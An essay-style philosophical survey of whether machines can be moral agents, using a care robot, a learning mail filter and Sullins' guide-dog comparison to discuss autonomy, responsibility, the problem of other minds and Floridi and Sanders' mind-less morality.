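# Degrees of moral agency in machines, and whether to treat apparently autonomous robots as autonomous

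## Moral agency, autonomy and the problem of other minds

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can properly hold to account for what it does. The standard example is a normal adult human. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be a moral agent, and the disagreement matters more in practice as engineers build robots that work for long stretches without a human operator. For example, a care robot that hands out medicines in a nursing home might withhold a heart drug from a resident one night, leaving her gravely ill by morning. It is unclear who, if anyone, would have done wrong.

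The robot may have done wrong, or the programmers who wrote its dosing rules, or the managers who left it alone on the night shift. Or perhaps nobody did, and the resident was unlucky in the way that someone harmed by a power cut is unlucky. The case is invented, and its robot is somewhat more advanced than those that Müller (2020) described in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Those robots lift patients, carry supplies or help people to eat, and they count as "care" robots only because they do tasks in places of care. The concepts needed to discuss the case are much older than robots, and most of them come from thinking about people.

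### Agents and patients

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can itself do wrong. The woman in the nursing home is a moral patient, and so is an infant. Starving an infant wrongs it, but it makes no sense to blame an infant for biting, so an infant is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Müller gives simple animals as another example, since they can feel pain but cannot make justified choices. He adds that philosophers normally take every agent to be a patient as well, as Kant's ethics implies. A robot might be an exception, since we can at least imagine one that is responsible for its conduct but cannot be harmed.

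Moral agency is also narrower than agency. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma counts anything that performs acts as an agent. This includes people and dogs but not trees, because growing leaves is not an act. A moral agent also has duties by which others may judge its conduct, and a dog has none. Software engineers use "agent" more loosely still, and Müller points out that several writers on "artificial moral agents" have borrowed this usage. In that sense, a machine can be an agent without raising any question of responsibility.

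### Control and knowledge

Aristotle seems to have been the first to construct a theory of moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* (2001). In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he limits praise and blame to what is voluntary and sets two conditions for voluntariness. The action must originate in the agent, without outside compulsion (control), and the agent must be aware of what it is doing or bringing about (knowledge). A human nurse who misses a dose because someone has locked her in a storeroom fails the control condition, while one who misses it because the pharmacist's chart wrongly lists the drug as discontinued fails the knowledge condition. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds both conditions at the core of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's work on punishment, as the capacity to grasp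 the considerations that bear on an action and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour.

On one view, a person has enough control over an action to be responsible for it only if she could have done otherwise, which nobody ever could if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. This matters for machines because an obvious reason for denying them responsibility is that their programs fix what they do. Harry Frankfurt attacked the view in 1969 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out. Jones is considering some action. Black wants him to do it and will interfere with his deliberation if he wavers. Jones does it on his own, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics ask how Black could be sure what Jones would do. If Black relies on a sign that guarantees Jones's choice,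 the example assumes determinism, and those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not grant that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee his choice, Jones may have had an alternative.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza sided with Frankfurt and built an account of control on his view. On their account, a responsible person acts from a process of deliberation that could have come out differently given good enough reasons, including moral ones, whereas a person under hypnosis would do the same thing whatever the reasons against it. By that test, the fact that a program fixed the care robot's output does not settle whether the robot is responsible. It also matters whether the output would have changed with the reasons, for example if the resident's pulse had faltered or if she had pleaded for the drug. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the agent's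 own, which makes the agent's history relevant, and a machine's makers largely determine its history.

The knowledge condition is also disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether a blameworthy person must be aware that her conduct is wrong all things considered, or need only believe the facts that make it wrong, or even just be capable of noticing them. Himma breaks the traditional requirement of knowing right from wrong into the abilities to form moral concepts, grasp basic principles such as the one against harming people, pick out the facts that make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in plain cases. A robot could do well at the later abilities, for example by matching a low pulse to a rule about low pulses, while it is quite unclear whether it has any concept of wrong.

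Failing a condition once differs from lacking the capacity to meet it. The nurse with the wrong chart has an excuse. Others may still demand care from her, and she showed as much as the chart allowed. A young child has what Gary Watson calls an exemption, because nobody can reasonably demand such care from a child. The distinction draws on P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson held that people take an "objective attitude" to exempt beings, which means managing, treating or training them rather than resenting them. An engineer who traces the missed dose to a software fault and patches it takes that attitude to the robot. Much of the dispute about machine moral agency is over whether anyone should ever take a different attitude to a machine.

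### Causing a harm, answering for it and liability

The word "responsible" has a purely causal sense, which implies no praise or blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2001 entry, heavy spring rain is responsible for thick vegetation. In the nursing home, even the causal claim needs care, because the robot did nothing. An omission may be only an absence, and some philosophers doubt that absences cause anything. One reply is that a harm can still depend on an omission in the way that matters, if the harm would not have happened had the agent acted. But that test alone would also count a passing visitor as responsible, since the resident would have been well if the visitor had given her the drug. The robot differs from the visitor because handing out drugs was its job, which is "responsibility" in another sense, a duty that comes with a role, as instructing the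 jury is a judge's responsibility.

Someone is responsible, or answerable, for a harm when others can rightly demand her reasons for the conduct that led to it. She is liable when they can also rightly blame or punish her. In *Answering for Crime*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff holds that responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for liability. A missed dose of medicine shows the difference. If a resident misses the dose because a drawer jams, the drawer causes the harm but is not answerable for it. If a nurse withholds the drug because the resident's blood pressure is too low for it, she must answer for the decision, but her answer clears her of blame. If she withholds it out of spite, she has no good answer and is liable to blame, and perhaps to prosecution.

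People can also be responsible for harms they cause at a distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a principle from Carolina Sartorio that an agent who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided that the conditions on knowledge hold. In practice, this means that she foresaw the likely result, or at least could and should have. A person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect has caused it, but her blame for it is in doubt. The programmers of the care robot never went near the drug trolley, but they are responsible for the robot's dosing rules. If those rules led to the missed dose in a way they should have foreseen, then on Sartorio's principle they are also responsible for the illness.

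### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers and moral philosophers mean different things by "autonomous". Operational autonomy is acting without direct control by anyone at the time, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it steers around furniture in an empty house. Self-government is acting on reasons and values that one can examine and revise. A nurse trained never to question a doctor governs herself if she comes to doubt that rule, gives it up, and refuses an order she judges dangerous. Müller draws much the same distinction. In his account, technical autonomy is relative and gradual, and depends on how far a system is free of human control. The stronger, philosophical notion is the basis for responsibility and personhood, and a system can have considerable technical autonomy without raising any issue of responsibility.

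An argument about autonomy fails if it switches between the two senses of the word. Someone might argue that the care robot acted autonomously when it withheld the drug, that whatever acts autonomously is responsible for what it does, and that the robot is therefore responsible. The first premise is true if "autonomously" means that nobody was directing the robot that night. But the second premise is plausible only if autonomy means self-government, since otherwise a robot vacuum cleaner would be responsible for a vase it knocks over. If the word has the same meaning in both premises, one of them is unsupported.

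The same mistake can be made in reverse. Even if a robot only follows its program and so does not govern itself, that does not mean its programmers controlled the dose. They may have been asleep, or unable to predict what the robot would do. Some philosophers think such cases leave a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but nobody can fairly hold either a human or the machine responsible.

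Philosophers also dispute how far an agent must be able to revise its own values. In an example of Susan Wolf's, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an evil dictator raises his son JoJo to be the same sort of sadist. JoJo wants to torture his subjects, is happy to be a man who wants this, and acts accordingly, so his conduct expresses his values as much as anyone's does. Wolf nevertheless argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that those values are wrong. Watson distinguishes attributing conduct to someone from holding him accountable for it. Conduct is attributable to someone when it shows what he stands for, as JoJo's surely does. Holding someone accountable means making demands on him and treating him adversely when he fails to meet them, which raises issues of fairness that attribution does not. Other philosophers,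 the "attributionists", deny that blame requires anything more than attributability. The same dispute would arise over a machine whose makers had instilled its values, as JoJo's father instilled his.

### The problem of other minds

Nobody can directly observe another being examining its values, a difficulty that predates machines. The problem of other minds is the question of what justifies believing that anyone but oneself has a mind, given that one observes only behaviour and bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* traces the problem to an asymmetry: a person mostly knows her own thoughts and feelings directly, but seems to know anyone else's through their behaviour. Better instruments would not remove this asymmetry. A. J. Ayer remarked that even telepathy would be "no better than the telephone", since an experience she came to share with someone else would then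 be her own. The encyclopedia also distinguishes a thin doubt, about what someone is feeling on a given occasion, from a thick one, about whether anyone else thinks or feels at all. Philosophers have mostly worked on the thick doubt, and three answers to it have been the most popular.

The oldest answer is the argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill stated in its classic form in 1865. A person who burns her hand feels pain and cries out. When others with bodies like hers burn their hands and cry out, she infers that they feel pain too. The usual objection is that she generalises from a single case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* compares her to someone who notices a box of tissues in one car out of two hundred on the freeway and concludes that all the others carry one. Ayer replied that she has observed many links between her feelings and her behaviour. Alec Hyslop and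 Frank Jackson answered, as an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* reports, that all those links concern one body, so some other bodies might behave the same way without a mind. They defend the argument on the grounds that one case is enough if it establishes a causal link. Hyslop later placed that link between brain states and mental states, because similar causes have similar effects, but similar effects may have quite different causes. This version of the argument depends on bodies being alike, so it offers little help in deciding whether a robot has a mind.

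Robert Pargetter (1984) preferred an inference to the best explanation. On his view, people have the same kind of reason to believe that mental states cause the behaviour of others as physicists have to believe in electrons, which nobody sees but which explain what physicists observe. Rival hypotheses, such as that God controls other people like puppets or that only one person's behaviour is caused by mental states, are worse explanations. This reasoning does not start from a single case, one's own, and it can extend to animals that behave quite unlike humans. David Chalmers has called it as good a solution as we are likely to get. Andrew Melnyk objected that observing behaviour from outside cannot support a belief about what a mental state is like. A man's wince may be evidence that something inside him causes it, but the idea that this something hurts comes from one's own experience. For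 that reason, some defenders now combine the inference with the argument from analogy. The inference is further complicated in the case of a machine, because its engineers may already have a rival explanation of its behaviour.

The third answer comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein and denies that behaviour is merely evidence for something hidden behind it. He contrasted symptoms, which support a hypothesis, with criteria, which belong to the use of a word. On this view, scratching is a criterion of itching because the concept of an itch already connects the two, and nobody had to discover the link by experiment. The connection is weaker than logical entailment, since people can pretend, but it is not an inductive inference either. Philosophers have struggled to define it precisely. For Crispin Wright, someone who sees the criteria of pain satisfied may reasonably claim that the other person is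 in pain if she knows of nothing that counts against it, though later evidence could still prove her wrong. John McDowell holds that behaviour which genuinely expresses pain cannot mislead in this way, and that a pretender's behaviour only appears to express it. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor saw Wittgenstein's view as a form of behaviourism. They argued in 1965 that a child who learns to talk about pain learns how to explain what people do, which leads back to explanation. Another standing objection is that a convention about words cannot close the gap between observed behaviour and an inner state.

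None of these answers has majority support among philosophers, as the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes.

### What a mental state does and what it is like

Functionalism seems to make the problem of other minds easy, because it defines a mental state by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a burning pain is the inner state that burns typically cause and that typically leads to wincing and crying out. If this definition is complete, careful observation of how people behave, and in what circumstances, will show that they have pains. Nothing in the definition restricts pain to biological systems. Hyslop objects that functionalism is a theory about minds in general, so nobody can know that it holds of other people's minds without already knowing that they have minds. Functionalism therefore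 cannot prove that they do.

A more familiar worry concerns phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Functionalists think an account of causes and effects can cover this too, but their opponents think it leaves out how pain feels. For the care robot, the issue is whether it feels anything when it detects a resident's distress and adjusts its behaviour.

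Philosophers disagree about whether a machine must be conscious to be morally responsible. Himma argues that it must, because praise and punishment make sense only towards beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. On his view, a machine without consciousness could not be a moral agent, however well it computed. Moritz Schlick's 1930 theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, holds instead that asking who is responsible means asking where punishment or reward would work as a motive for future conduct. On this theory, a machine that changed its behaviour under correction might qualify as responsible even without an inner life. R. Jay Wallace objects that approaches of this kind leave out the attitude that blame expresses towards the particular person who did wrong. They could also, in exceptional cases, justify treating someone as guilty whom everyone knows to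 be innocent.

An inquiry into the missed dose would have to ask three questions, which also apply to any machine whose conduct does good or harm. The first is how autonomous the system is, which depends on whether someone was directing it at the time and, if nobody was, whether it could examine and revise the values on which it acted. The second is what its makers are responsible for, given what they built and what they should have foreseen. The third is what anyone can know of its mind, since an observer has only its apparent autonomy, meaning behaviour that leads people to see a system as directing itself, whether or not it does.

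## The learning mail filter and moral agency without a mind

An e-mail filter that learns from its user's corrections is one of the simplest machines that philosophers have proposed as a moral agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, which they called "mind-less morality". Their view contradicts Himma's view that a moral agent must be conscious, and it drops the usual requirement that a moral agent can be blamed for what it does. Floridi (2014) restated the argument in *Artificial agents and their moral nature* with worked examples, including a mail filter.

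Suppose a woman waiting for surgery gets so many routine messages from her hospital that she starts marking them as junk, and her mail filter learns to move them to the junk folder. When the hospital writes that her operation will take place two weeks early, the filter junks that message too, and she misses the operation. Floridi and Sanders think a filter can be the moral source of a harm, though most people would say this one caused harm only in the way a jammed drawer might. Floridi and Sanders base their case on a method for describing systems, which John Sullins later applied to robots.

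### Describing the filter

The method of abstraction starts with a choice of what to observe. An observable is a variable, such as the temperature of a room, that stands for some feature of a system and has a definite range of possible values. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Floridi illustrates the idea with three people discussing what seems to be a car. A collector mentions its anti-theft device and single owner, a hobby mechanic mentions that the engine is not the original, and an economist mentions the price of spare parts. They describe the same object at different levels of abstraction, and all of them may be right. One level is lower than another if it includes all the other's observables and adds more.

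The filter's owner sees the messages that arrive, the folder each one ends up in, and the corrections she makes. These observables make up the user's level. The engineer's level adds the program's code and the numbers it has stored.

The next step is to describe the system as a set of states and rules for moving between them. Some of these transitions take input from the environment or give output to it, as when a message arrives and the filter sorts it. Others are internal, with no prompt observable at the chosen level, as when the filter empties the junk folder overnight. Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent at a given level if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at that level. An interactive system responds to a stimulus by changing state, an autonomous one can also change state without a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the transition rules themselves.

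A rock filmed for thirty seconds meets none of these criteria. This verdict depends on the level, because a film lasting centuries would show the weather eroding the rock, and the rock would then count as interactive. A hospital thermostat that reads the temperature and the patients' condition, and turns a heater on or off, is interactive. It is not autonomous, because it changes only in response to readings, and it is not adaptable, because the same readings always produce the same result.

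The filter is interactive because it sorts whatever arrives, and autonomous at the user's level because it empties the junk folder overnight. Adaptability is harder to judge. Suppose the filter scores words, giving "hospital" 2 points and "appointment" 3, and sends any message with more than 5 points to the junk folder. A reminder with both words scores 5 and reaches the inbox. The owner marks it as junk, and the filter adds a point to each word. The next reminder with both words scores 3 + 4 = 7 and goes to the junk folder. At the user's level, the filter has treated two similar messages differently, so its sorting rule has changed and it is adaptable.

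At the engineer's level, the points are part of the filter's state, and the filter follows one fixed rule: it adds up the points for each message, sends any message over 5 to the junk folder, and adds a point to each word in a message that the owner marks as junk. Only the state has changed, so the filter is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

| System | What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
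|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Thirty seconds of video | No | No | No |
| Hospital thermostat | Patients' data, room temperature, heater | Yes | No | No |
| Mail filter | Messages, folders, corrections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mail filter | The same, plus the code and the points | Yes | Yes | No |

Floridi reaches the same conclusion about Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Menace has a box for each of some 300 positions, and coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random. If Menace loses, she takes out a bead for every move it made. If it draws or wins, she adds beads for those moves, so that over many games it stops losing. An observer can't see Menace learn from a single game but can from a long series, and at that level Menace is an agent. Someone who also looks inside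 the boxes sees the operator adding and removing beads by fixed rules, and at that level Menace is not an agent.

### From agent to moral agent

On this account, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. The idea grew out of *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (Floridi and Sanders, 2001), which started from the traditional division between moral evil, such as war and torture, which humans bring about, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and famine. Floridi and Sanders thought that autonomous programs had produced a new class of hybrid cases. The hidden hospital message fits neither traditional category well, since nobody wanted to hide it and it wasn't a natural disaster.

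Floridi supports the condition with a thought experiment about two hospital carers, H and W. Both record how patients are doing, make decisions without prompting, and revise their procedures based on past successes and failures. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is human and the other is a machine, but an observer who knows them only through their conduct cannot tell which. If she regards both as moral agents, she has to accept that a machine can be one.

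She might, however, regard both as moral agents only because she thinks both have reasons for what they do. If she then learned that one of them had no reasons, she could withdraw her judgement about that one. The two could still have differed in the respect that matters, even though she could not tell them apart. But the thought experiment does give her reason to say what that respect is.

Floridi and Sanders use a threshold function to decide whether a moral agent is good or bad. The function combines the values of the agent's observables into a single value, and the agent is good if that value never exceeds a tolerance that people fix in advance. For a mail filter, Floridi suggests using the percentage of messages that it sorts wrongly. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, a filter that misplaces 14 messages out of 2,000 has a value of 0.7 per cent and is good. In 2001, he and Sanders had called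 a filter's action bad if it sorted any message wrongly, which is a harsh standard for a program that is still learning.

But one of those 14 messages could be about the operation, and a simple percentage gives that mistake the same weight as a lost newsletter. An engineer could count it as a thousand mistakes, but she would first have to decide how much a missed operation matters. Floridi accepts that the tolerance comes from people's ethical judgement, and the same must be true of the weights. The function applies a moral judgement that people have already made. That may be useful, but people could set a tolerance for a water pump in the same way, and nobody would conclude that the pump was a moral agent.

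### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi concedes that blaming a piece of software would be ridiculous. He therefore separates accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for something morally good or evil if it is the source. To be responsible as well, it must have had the right intentional states, such as knowing what it was doing and meaning to do it. The filter is accountable for hiding the hospital's message but not responsible for it.

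This is a thinner notion of accountability than the usual one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Helen Nissenbaum and Arthur Kuflik treat accountability, or answerability, as crucial to responsibility. A hospital clerk who threw the letter away would be answerable in that sense, because the patient could demand her reasons. The patient can also find out that the message scored 7 points, which explains what the filter did but is not a reason the filter had for doing it.

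Floridi relies on examples to show that moral agency can exist without responsibility. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother, so he was the source of an evil for which he was not responsible. This example gives little support for calling the filter a moral agent, because Oedipus was the kind of being that can be responsible and was excused because he did not know who his parents were, whereas the filter is exempt from responsibility altogether. Parents also judge the conduct of children who are too young to be responsible, though they do so partly to help them become responsible. The closest parallel to the filter is a search-and-rescue dog, which saves lives even though the search is only a game to it. But someone can agree that the dog does a great deal of good and still deny that dogs are moral agents.

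He also answers the objection that machines have no goals, saying that an observer can add goal-directed behaviour to the level of abstraction and that many machines will show it. He answers the objection that machines have no intentions by saying that nobody can readily check another agent's intentions, and that intentions matter only when people go on to ask about responsibility. A consequentialist, who judges conduct by its results, could regard even humans without thoughts or feelings as sources of good and harm.

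The sanctions Floridi proposes for software suit this thin kind of accountability. He would replace the disapproval shown to a human wrongdoer with monitoring and modifying the program, isolation with moving it to a disconnected part of the network, and execution with deleting it without a backup. Antivirus software already offers similar options for infected files. The patient could retrain her filter, disconnect it from her mailbox or delete it. Floridi also suggests that society may need agencies to police artificial agents, as it has police and courts for people. He thinks most of the Association for Computing Machinery's 1992 code of ethics could serve as part of the specification for such agents.

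None of these measures is a punishment. Floridi compares them to building up a river's banks to prevent a flood. In Strawson's terms, people would keep to the objective attitude. The reason for talking of accountability at all is largely practical. Large teams write software, often using components from elsewhere, and it keeps changing after release, so there may be no individual who deserves the blame when something goes wrong. If people can name the program as the source of the harm, they are less likely to blame a human unfairly.

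But they may also stop looking too soon. An inquiry into the missed operation might find that the hospital sent urgent news in the same format as its routine reminders, and that the developers had considered a warning for messages from doctors but left it out to save time. Calling the filter accountable makes these findings easier to miss, though it does not rule them out.

### What the observer leaves out

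The filter is an agent at its owner's level but not at the engineer's, so agency may seem to depend on the observer's ignorance. Floridi encourages this suspicion by saying that the moral accountability of software became a critical issue only when users began to download programs whose code they could not see, and that a level which hides the code is appropriate for such programs. A company might then end its filter's agency by publishing the code, even if the code stayed the same.

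However, leaving something out of a description is different from not knowing it. An engineer who knows the code by heart can still consider only the messages, folders and corrections, and she will find the filter adaptable at that level. Suppose a neuroscientist could describe a nurse's brain completely, as a physical state that changes according to fixed laws. Anything the nurse learned would then be a change of state under an unchanging rule, like a change in the filter's points. She would not be adaptable at that level either, but she would still be an agent. The filter's learning disappears at the level of the code, but this therefore cannot show by itself that the filter is not an agent.

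This still leaves open which level matters for morality. Floridi argues that not every level is acceptable, because people can rank levels by how informative they are, how well they explain things and how well they fit the data. By those standards, the engineer's level looks better than the user's, and at the engineer's level the filter is not an agent. Similarly, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argued in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) that a program with a control table it cannot modify is not a moral agent from the designer's point of view.

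Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, attacked the choice of level. According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, Johnson and Miller argued that morality already belongs to a particular level, with its own concepts and standards. In their view, changing the level cannot by itself extend those concepts to more things, and to suppose it can is to assume what needs proving. Floridi and Sanders could answer that the boundaries of moral concepts have moved before, for instance when people began to hold companies to account. But companies consist of people who can give reasons, so the precedent does not easily extend to a mail filter.

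Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, denies that there are any natural levels of abstraction. Floridi appeals to such levels, for example when he says that speech-recognition software is an agent at some natural levels. Lucas also finds the examples problematic and concludes that the level used for moral agency is too artificial and too simple to be a natural characterisation of morality.

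The thermostat supports his complaint about the examples. Floridi says that his hospital thermostat is not adaptable, but Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri report that he counts an ordinary thermostat as adaptable, though not autonomous. Perhaps the difference depends on whether the observer can see the dial. When someone turns it from 18 to 20 degrees, an observer who cannot see it finds that the rule for switching on the heater has changed. For an observer who can see it, the dial's position is part of the thermostat's state, and the rule has not changed. If so, a slight change in what the observer sees can change whether even a very simple device counts as adaptable.

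### How much the account lets in

Floridi says that most things are not agents at any level, and he thinks it would be absurd to ask about the moral accountability of a magnetic strip that holds a kitchen knife. But he does count as an agent a paint that warns engineers of possible fractures by changing its electrical properties when the structure under it vibrates. He says it is an agent at a level that shows the vibrations and the electrical changes but not how the paint works. Since such paint on a bridge could save lives, it would seem to be a moral agent too. It is doubtful, though, whether the paint meets the criteria for agency, because a change in its electrical properties is a change of state and need not involve any change of rule.

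He also imagines a computer game that learns the way Menace does. If it still loses after a set number of practice games, players will find it too easy and it may fail in the market. On his account, the software has then behaved unethically, though most people would just call it a bad game.

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri blame this kind of result on the purely functional criteria. They distinguish behaviour, which only has causes, from action, which can also be explained by the agent's beliefs, desires and reasons. A program that screens job applicants may have serious moral effects without understanding anything about justice or harm. In their view, it has a moral role but is not a moral agent. Brey (2014) offers a similar alternative, in which artefacts can be "moral factors" in the networks of people and things they belong to.

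They also object that being unobservable is no reason to leave out mental states. People never feel each other's pain, yet it is central to how they judge one another. This is correct, but Floridi and Sanders can accept it, because they set mental states aside when identifying moral agents and leave room for them when judging responsibility. They can give the same reply when Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri point out that describing a driverless car as a decision-maker does not give it a mind, since mind-less morality does not require the car to have one.

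A defender could add that all these criticisms assume the human-centred view that Floridi and Sanders set out to replace. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri reject this defence. They argue that the link between agency and mind comes from the concept of action and is not just a prejudice in favour of humans. If they are right, the filter cannot do wrong, however much harm it causes, because it does not act in the relevant sense. Even if they are wrong, the filter can do wrong only in a sense that has no bearing on whether anyone should resent it, punish it or ask for its reasons, so the dispute matters less in practice than the phrase "moral agent" suggests.

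The word "autonomous" suggests more than this account means by it. Here, a system is autonomous if it can change state without responding directly to its surroundings, which is different from operating without human control or governing itself. A thermostat that runs all winter without human control is not autonomous in this sense, because it changes only in response to its readings. A pendulum is, according to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri's report of the examples, but nobody would say that it governs itself. Yet Floridi describes the hospital carers as changing state in a self-governed way. He also answers the objection that machines are not free by saying that they could have acted differently had they chosen differently. The filter would have sorted the hospital's message differently if its points had been different. But meeting the three criteria does not show that it chose anything,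 and it could not consider whether its points were right.

In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) is suspicious of any appeal to a special human autonomy. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguish the engineer's sense of "autonomy" from "true" autonomy, the capacity to choose freely how to act, which they reserve for humans. Tollon objects that this distinction relies on libertarianism about free will, the disputed theory that humans choose freely and that free choice is incompatible with determinism. He also rejects Johnson and Miller's argument that a traffic light and an officer directing traffic do the same job but are not morally the same, because he thinks it rests on a human-centred intuition about responsibility.

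Partly because of the problem of other minds, Tollon wants to replace such views with a functional account of moral agency, which does not require inner mental states. He goes further than Floridi and Sanders on responsibility. He thinks a machine may one day be morally responsible for something no human is responsible for, whether or not anyone could punish the machine.

A test of moral agency can be stricter than the three criteria without assuming libertarianism. Fischer and Ravizza's test, for example, requires responsiveness to reasons, and the filter fails it. The filter would have delivered the hospital's message if the words had scored fewer points, but the importance of the operation did not affect the score. A message warning the patient that she would die without surgery would also have gone to the junk folder if it had contained the words "hospital" and "appointment".

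## The guide dog, the robot nurse and degrees of moral agency

A guide dog that refuses to step off the kerb when a car is coming responds to the danger, whereas the mail filter could not respond to the urgency of the hospital's message. The dog learned to do this from a trainer, so its good conduct is partly the trainer's work. *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (Sullins, 2006) uses guide dogs to argue that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. Sullins builds on Floridi and Sanders's mind-less morality, but he requires more of a machine than they do and thinks agency comes in degrees.

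### Why Sullins starts with a dog

Sullins finds it too simple to treat a robot as only a tool and give its designers and users all the praise or blame for what it does. People usually blame the user when someone is hurt with a tool, but this reasoning does not fit domestic dogs, a technology people have had for millennia. Dogs count as technology if technology means shaping nature to human ends, since people breed them for particular jobs and train them to obey. When a guide dog leads a blind woman safely across town, people praise the dog as well as the trainer.

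Sullins sees two ways to defend this praise. The less controversial is that a thing that performs its function well has as much moral value as the actions it makes possible. The more controversial is that a dog has its own wants and well-being, and that this limited autonomy gives it a claim to moral rights and possibly "some meagre moral responsibilities". In 2006 he thought no robot was, or soon would be, the mental equal of a guide dog, but that some robots already had more in common with a guide dog than with a hammer.

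Neither defence applies easily to robots. If performing a valuable function well were enough, a pacemaker would deserve the same praise as the dog. Requiring wants and well-being excludes the pacemaker, but it also excludes any robot that lacks them. Praise for a dog may also be partly a training method, since hearing "good dog" makes it more likely to stop at the next kerb. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, also challenges the use of the comparison to argue for holding robots responsible. The comparison does show, however, that a being can contribute to a good result through its own abilities even when it acquired them through someone else's training.

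### Three questions about a robot

Sullins sets aside telerobots, such as NASA's Mars rovers and the Predator drone, which an operator controls from a distance. Humans make all the major decisions for these machines, so they also do the moral reasoning and take the praise or blame. An autonomous robot makes at least some of the major decisions about its actions using its own programming. Its programmers are partly responsible for what it does, much as parents influence a person's moral decisions but are not their only cause. Sullins concludes that some of the moral agency may lie with the robot, as one member of a community that also includes its builders, sellers and users.

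He then asks three questions about the robot, each at a reasonable level of abstraction:

- Is it significantly autonomous? It is if no other agent or user has direct control of it. A robot that is temporarily behaving as a telerobot does not qualify.
- Is its behaviour intentional? It is if the behaviour is so complex that an observer has to explain it by ascribing to the robot an intention or predisposition to do good or harm.
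- Is it in a position of responsibility? It is if an observer can make sense of the behaviour only by assuming that the robot has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

A robot that passes all three tests is a moral agent. If it works with other machines, Sullins would apply the same tests to the group. The intentions and beliefs need only be apparent, partly because he thinks nobody could prove that humans have real ones. He also does not require the kind of free will Selmer Bringsjord demands, since he suspects that people may lack it too.

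Sullins's test of autonomy allows for degrees. A robot has what he calls effective autonomy if it achieves its goals by acting independently, and the better it achieves them, the more agency he ascribes to it. He says the machine has moral agency when this agency causes moral good or harm. But he also says that autonomy is not sufficient, and that it does not make bacteria, ecosystems or computer viruses responsible moral agents. These claims are consistent only if "moral agency" has a weak sense in the first, close to what Floridi and Sanders call accountability.

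### The vacuum cleaner and the nurse

A robot vacuum cleaner passes the test of autonomy but fails the other two. Its owner may say it "wants" to get under the sofa, but its sensors and program for covering the floor explain the route just as well. If it crushes a hearing aid on the carpet, nobody needs to suppose it meant harm or neglected a duty.

Suppose a nursing-home resident refuses her heart drug one night because it makes her dizzy. A robot nurse asks what she felt, measures her blood pressure, delays the dose and wakes the human nurse on call. The next night, it asks about the dizziness before it offers the drug. It is hard to explain this behaviour without saying that the robot was trying to spare her harm and believed it had a duty to care for her. Sullins would call such a robot a moral agent, provided its programming is complex enough for it to understand its role in the health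 system's responsibility towards the patient. He added that nobody was offering such a machine at the time.

"Understand" seems to imply more than his tests require, since they accept merely apparent beliefs. The tests also leave out where the robot's considerate behaviour comes from. Wendell Wallach studies how to build moral decision-making into machines, and Yale Scientific's description of his work mentions a patient who refuses medication as a situation designers can foresee and program for directly. If they scripted every step the robot nurse took that night, the robot would look just as thoughtful, though its designers had done all the thinking beforehand. An observer on the ward might not notice the difference until the robot met a problem nobody had foreseen.

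### Machines treated like guard dogs

Many robots would fall between the vacuum cleaner and the nurse. Sullins says that a machine that has autonomy and intentionality but is less capable than the nurse is not a full moral agent. People would need a good reason to destroy or interfere with it, but they would not have to treat it as an equal. Employers should not use it as if it were a full moral agent.

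He expected such machines to cause particular trouble in police work and war. He would treat them there much as people treat guard dogs. The most significant moral question is whether to own and operate one, and its owners and operators deserve most of the praise or blame for what it does. For example, a warehouse owner who buys an aggressive dog and leaves the gate open is mostly to blame when it bites the postman.

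Sullins does not say who should bear the rest of the blame. It need not fall on the dog, because a trainer may have taught it to attack or a breeder may have sold it as gentle. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* also uses dogs as a model, calling them "lesser moral agents". People can trust dogs to follow some rules under some temptations, but owners remain responsible for them. The reviewer expects experience with such agents to be more useful for the foreseeable future than the full model of human ethics.

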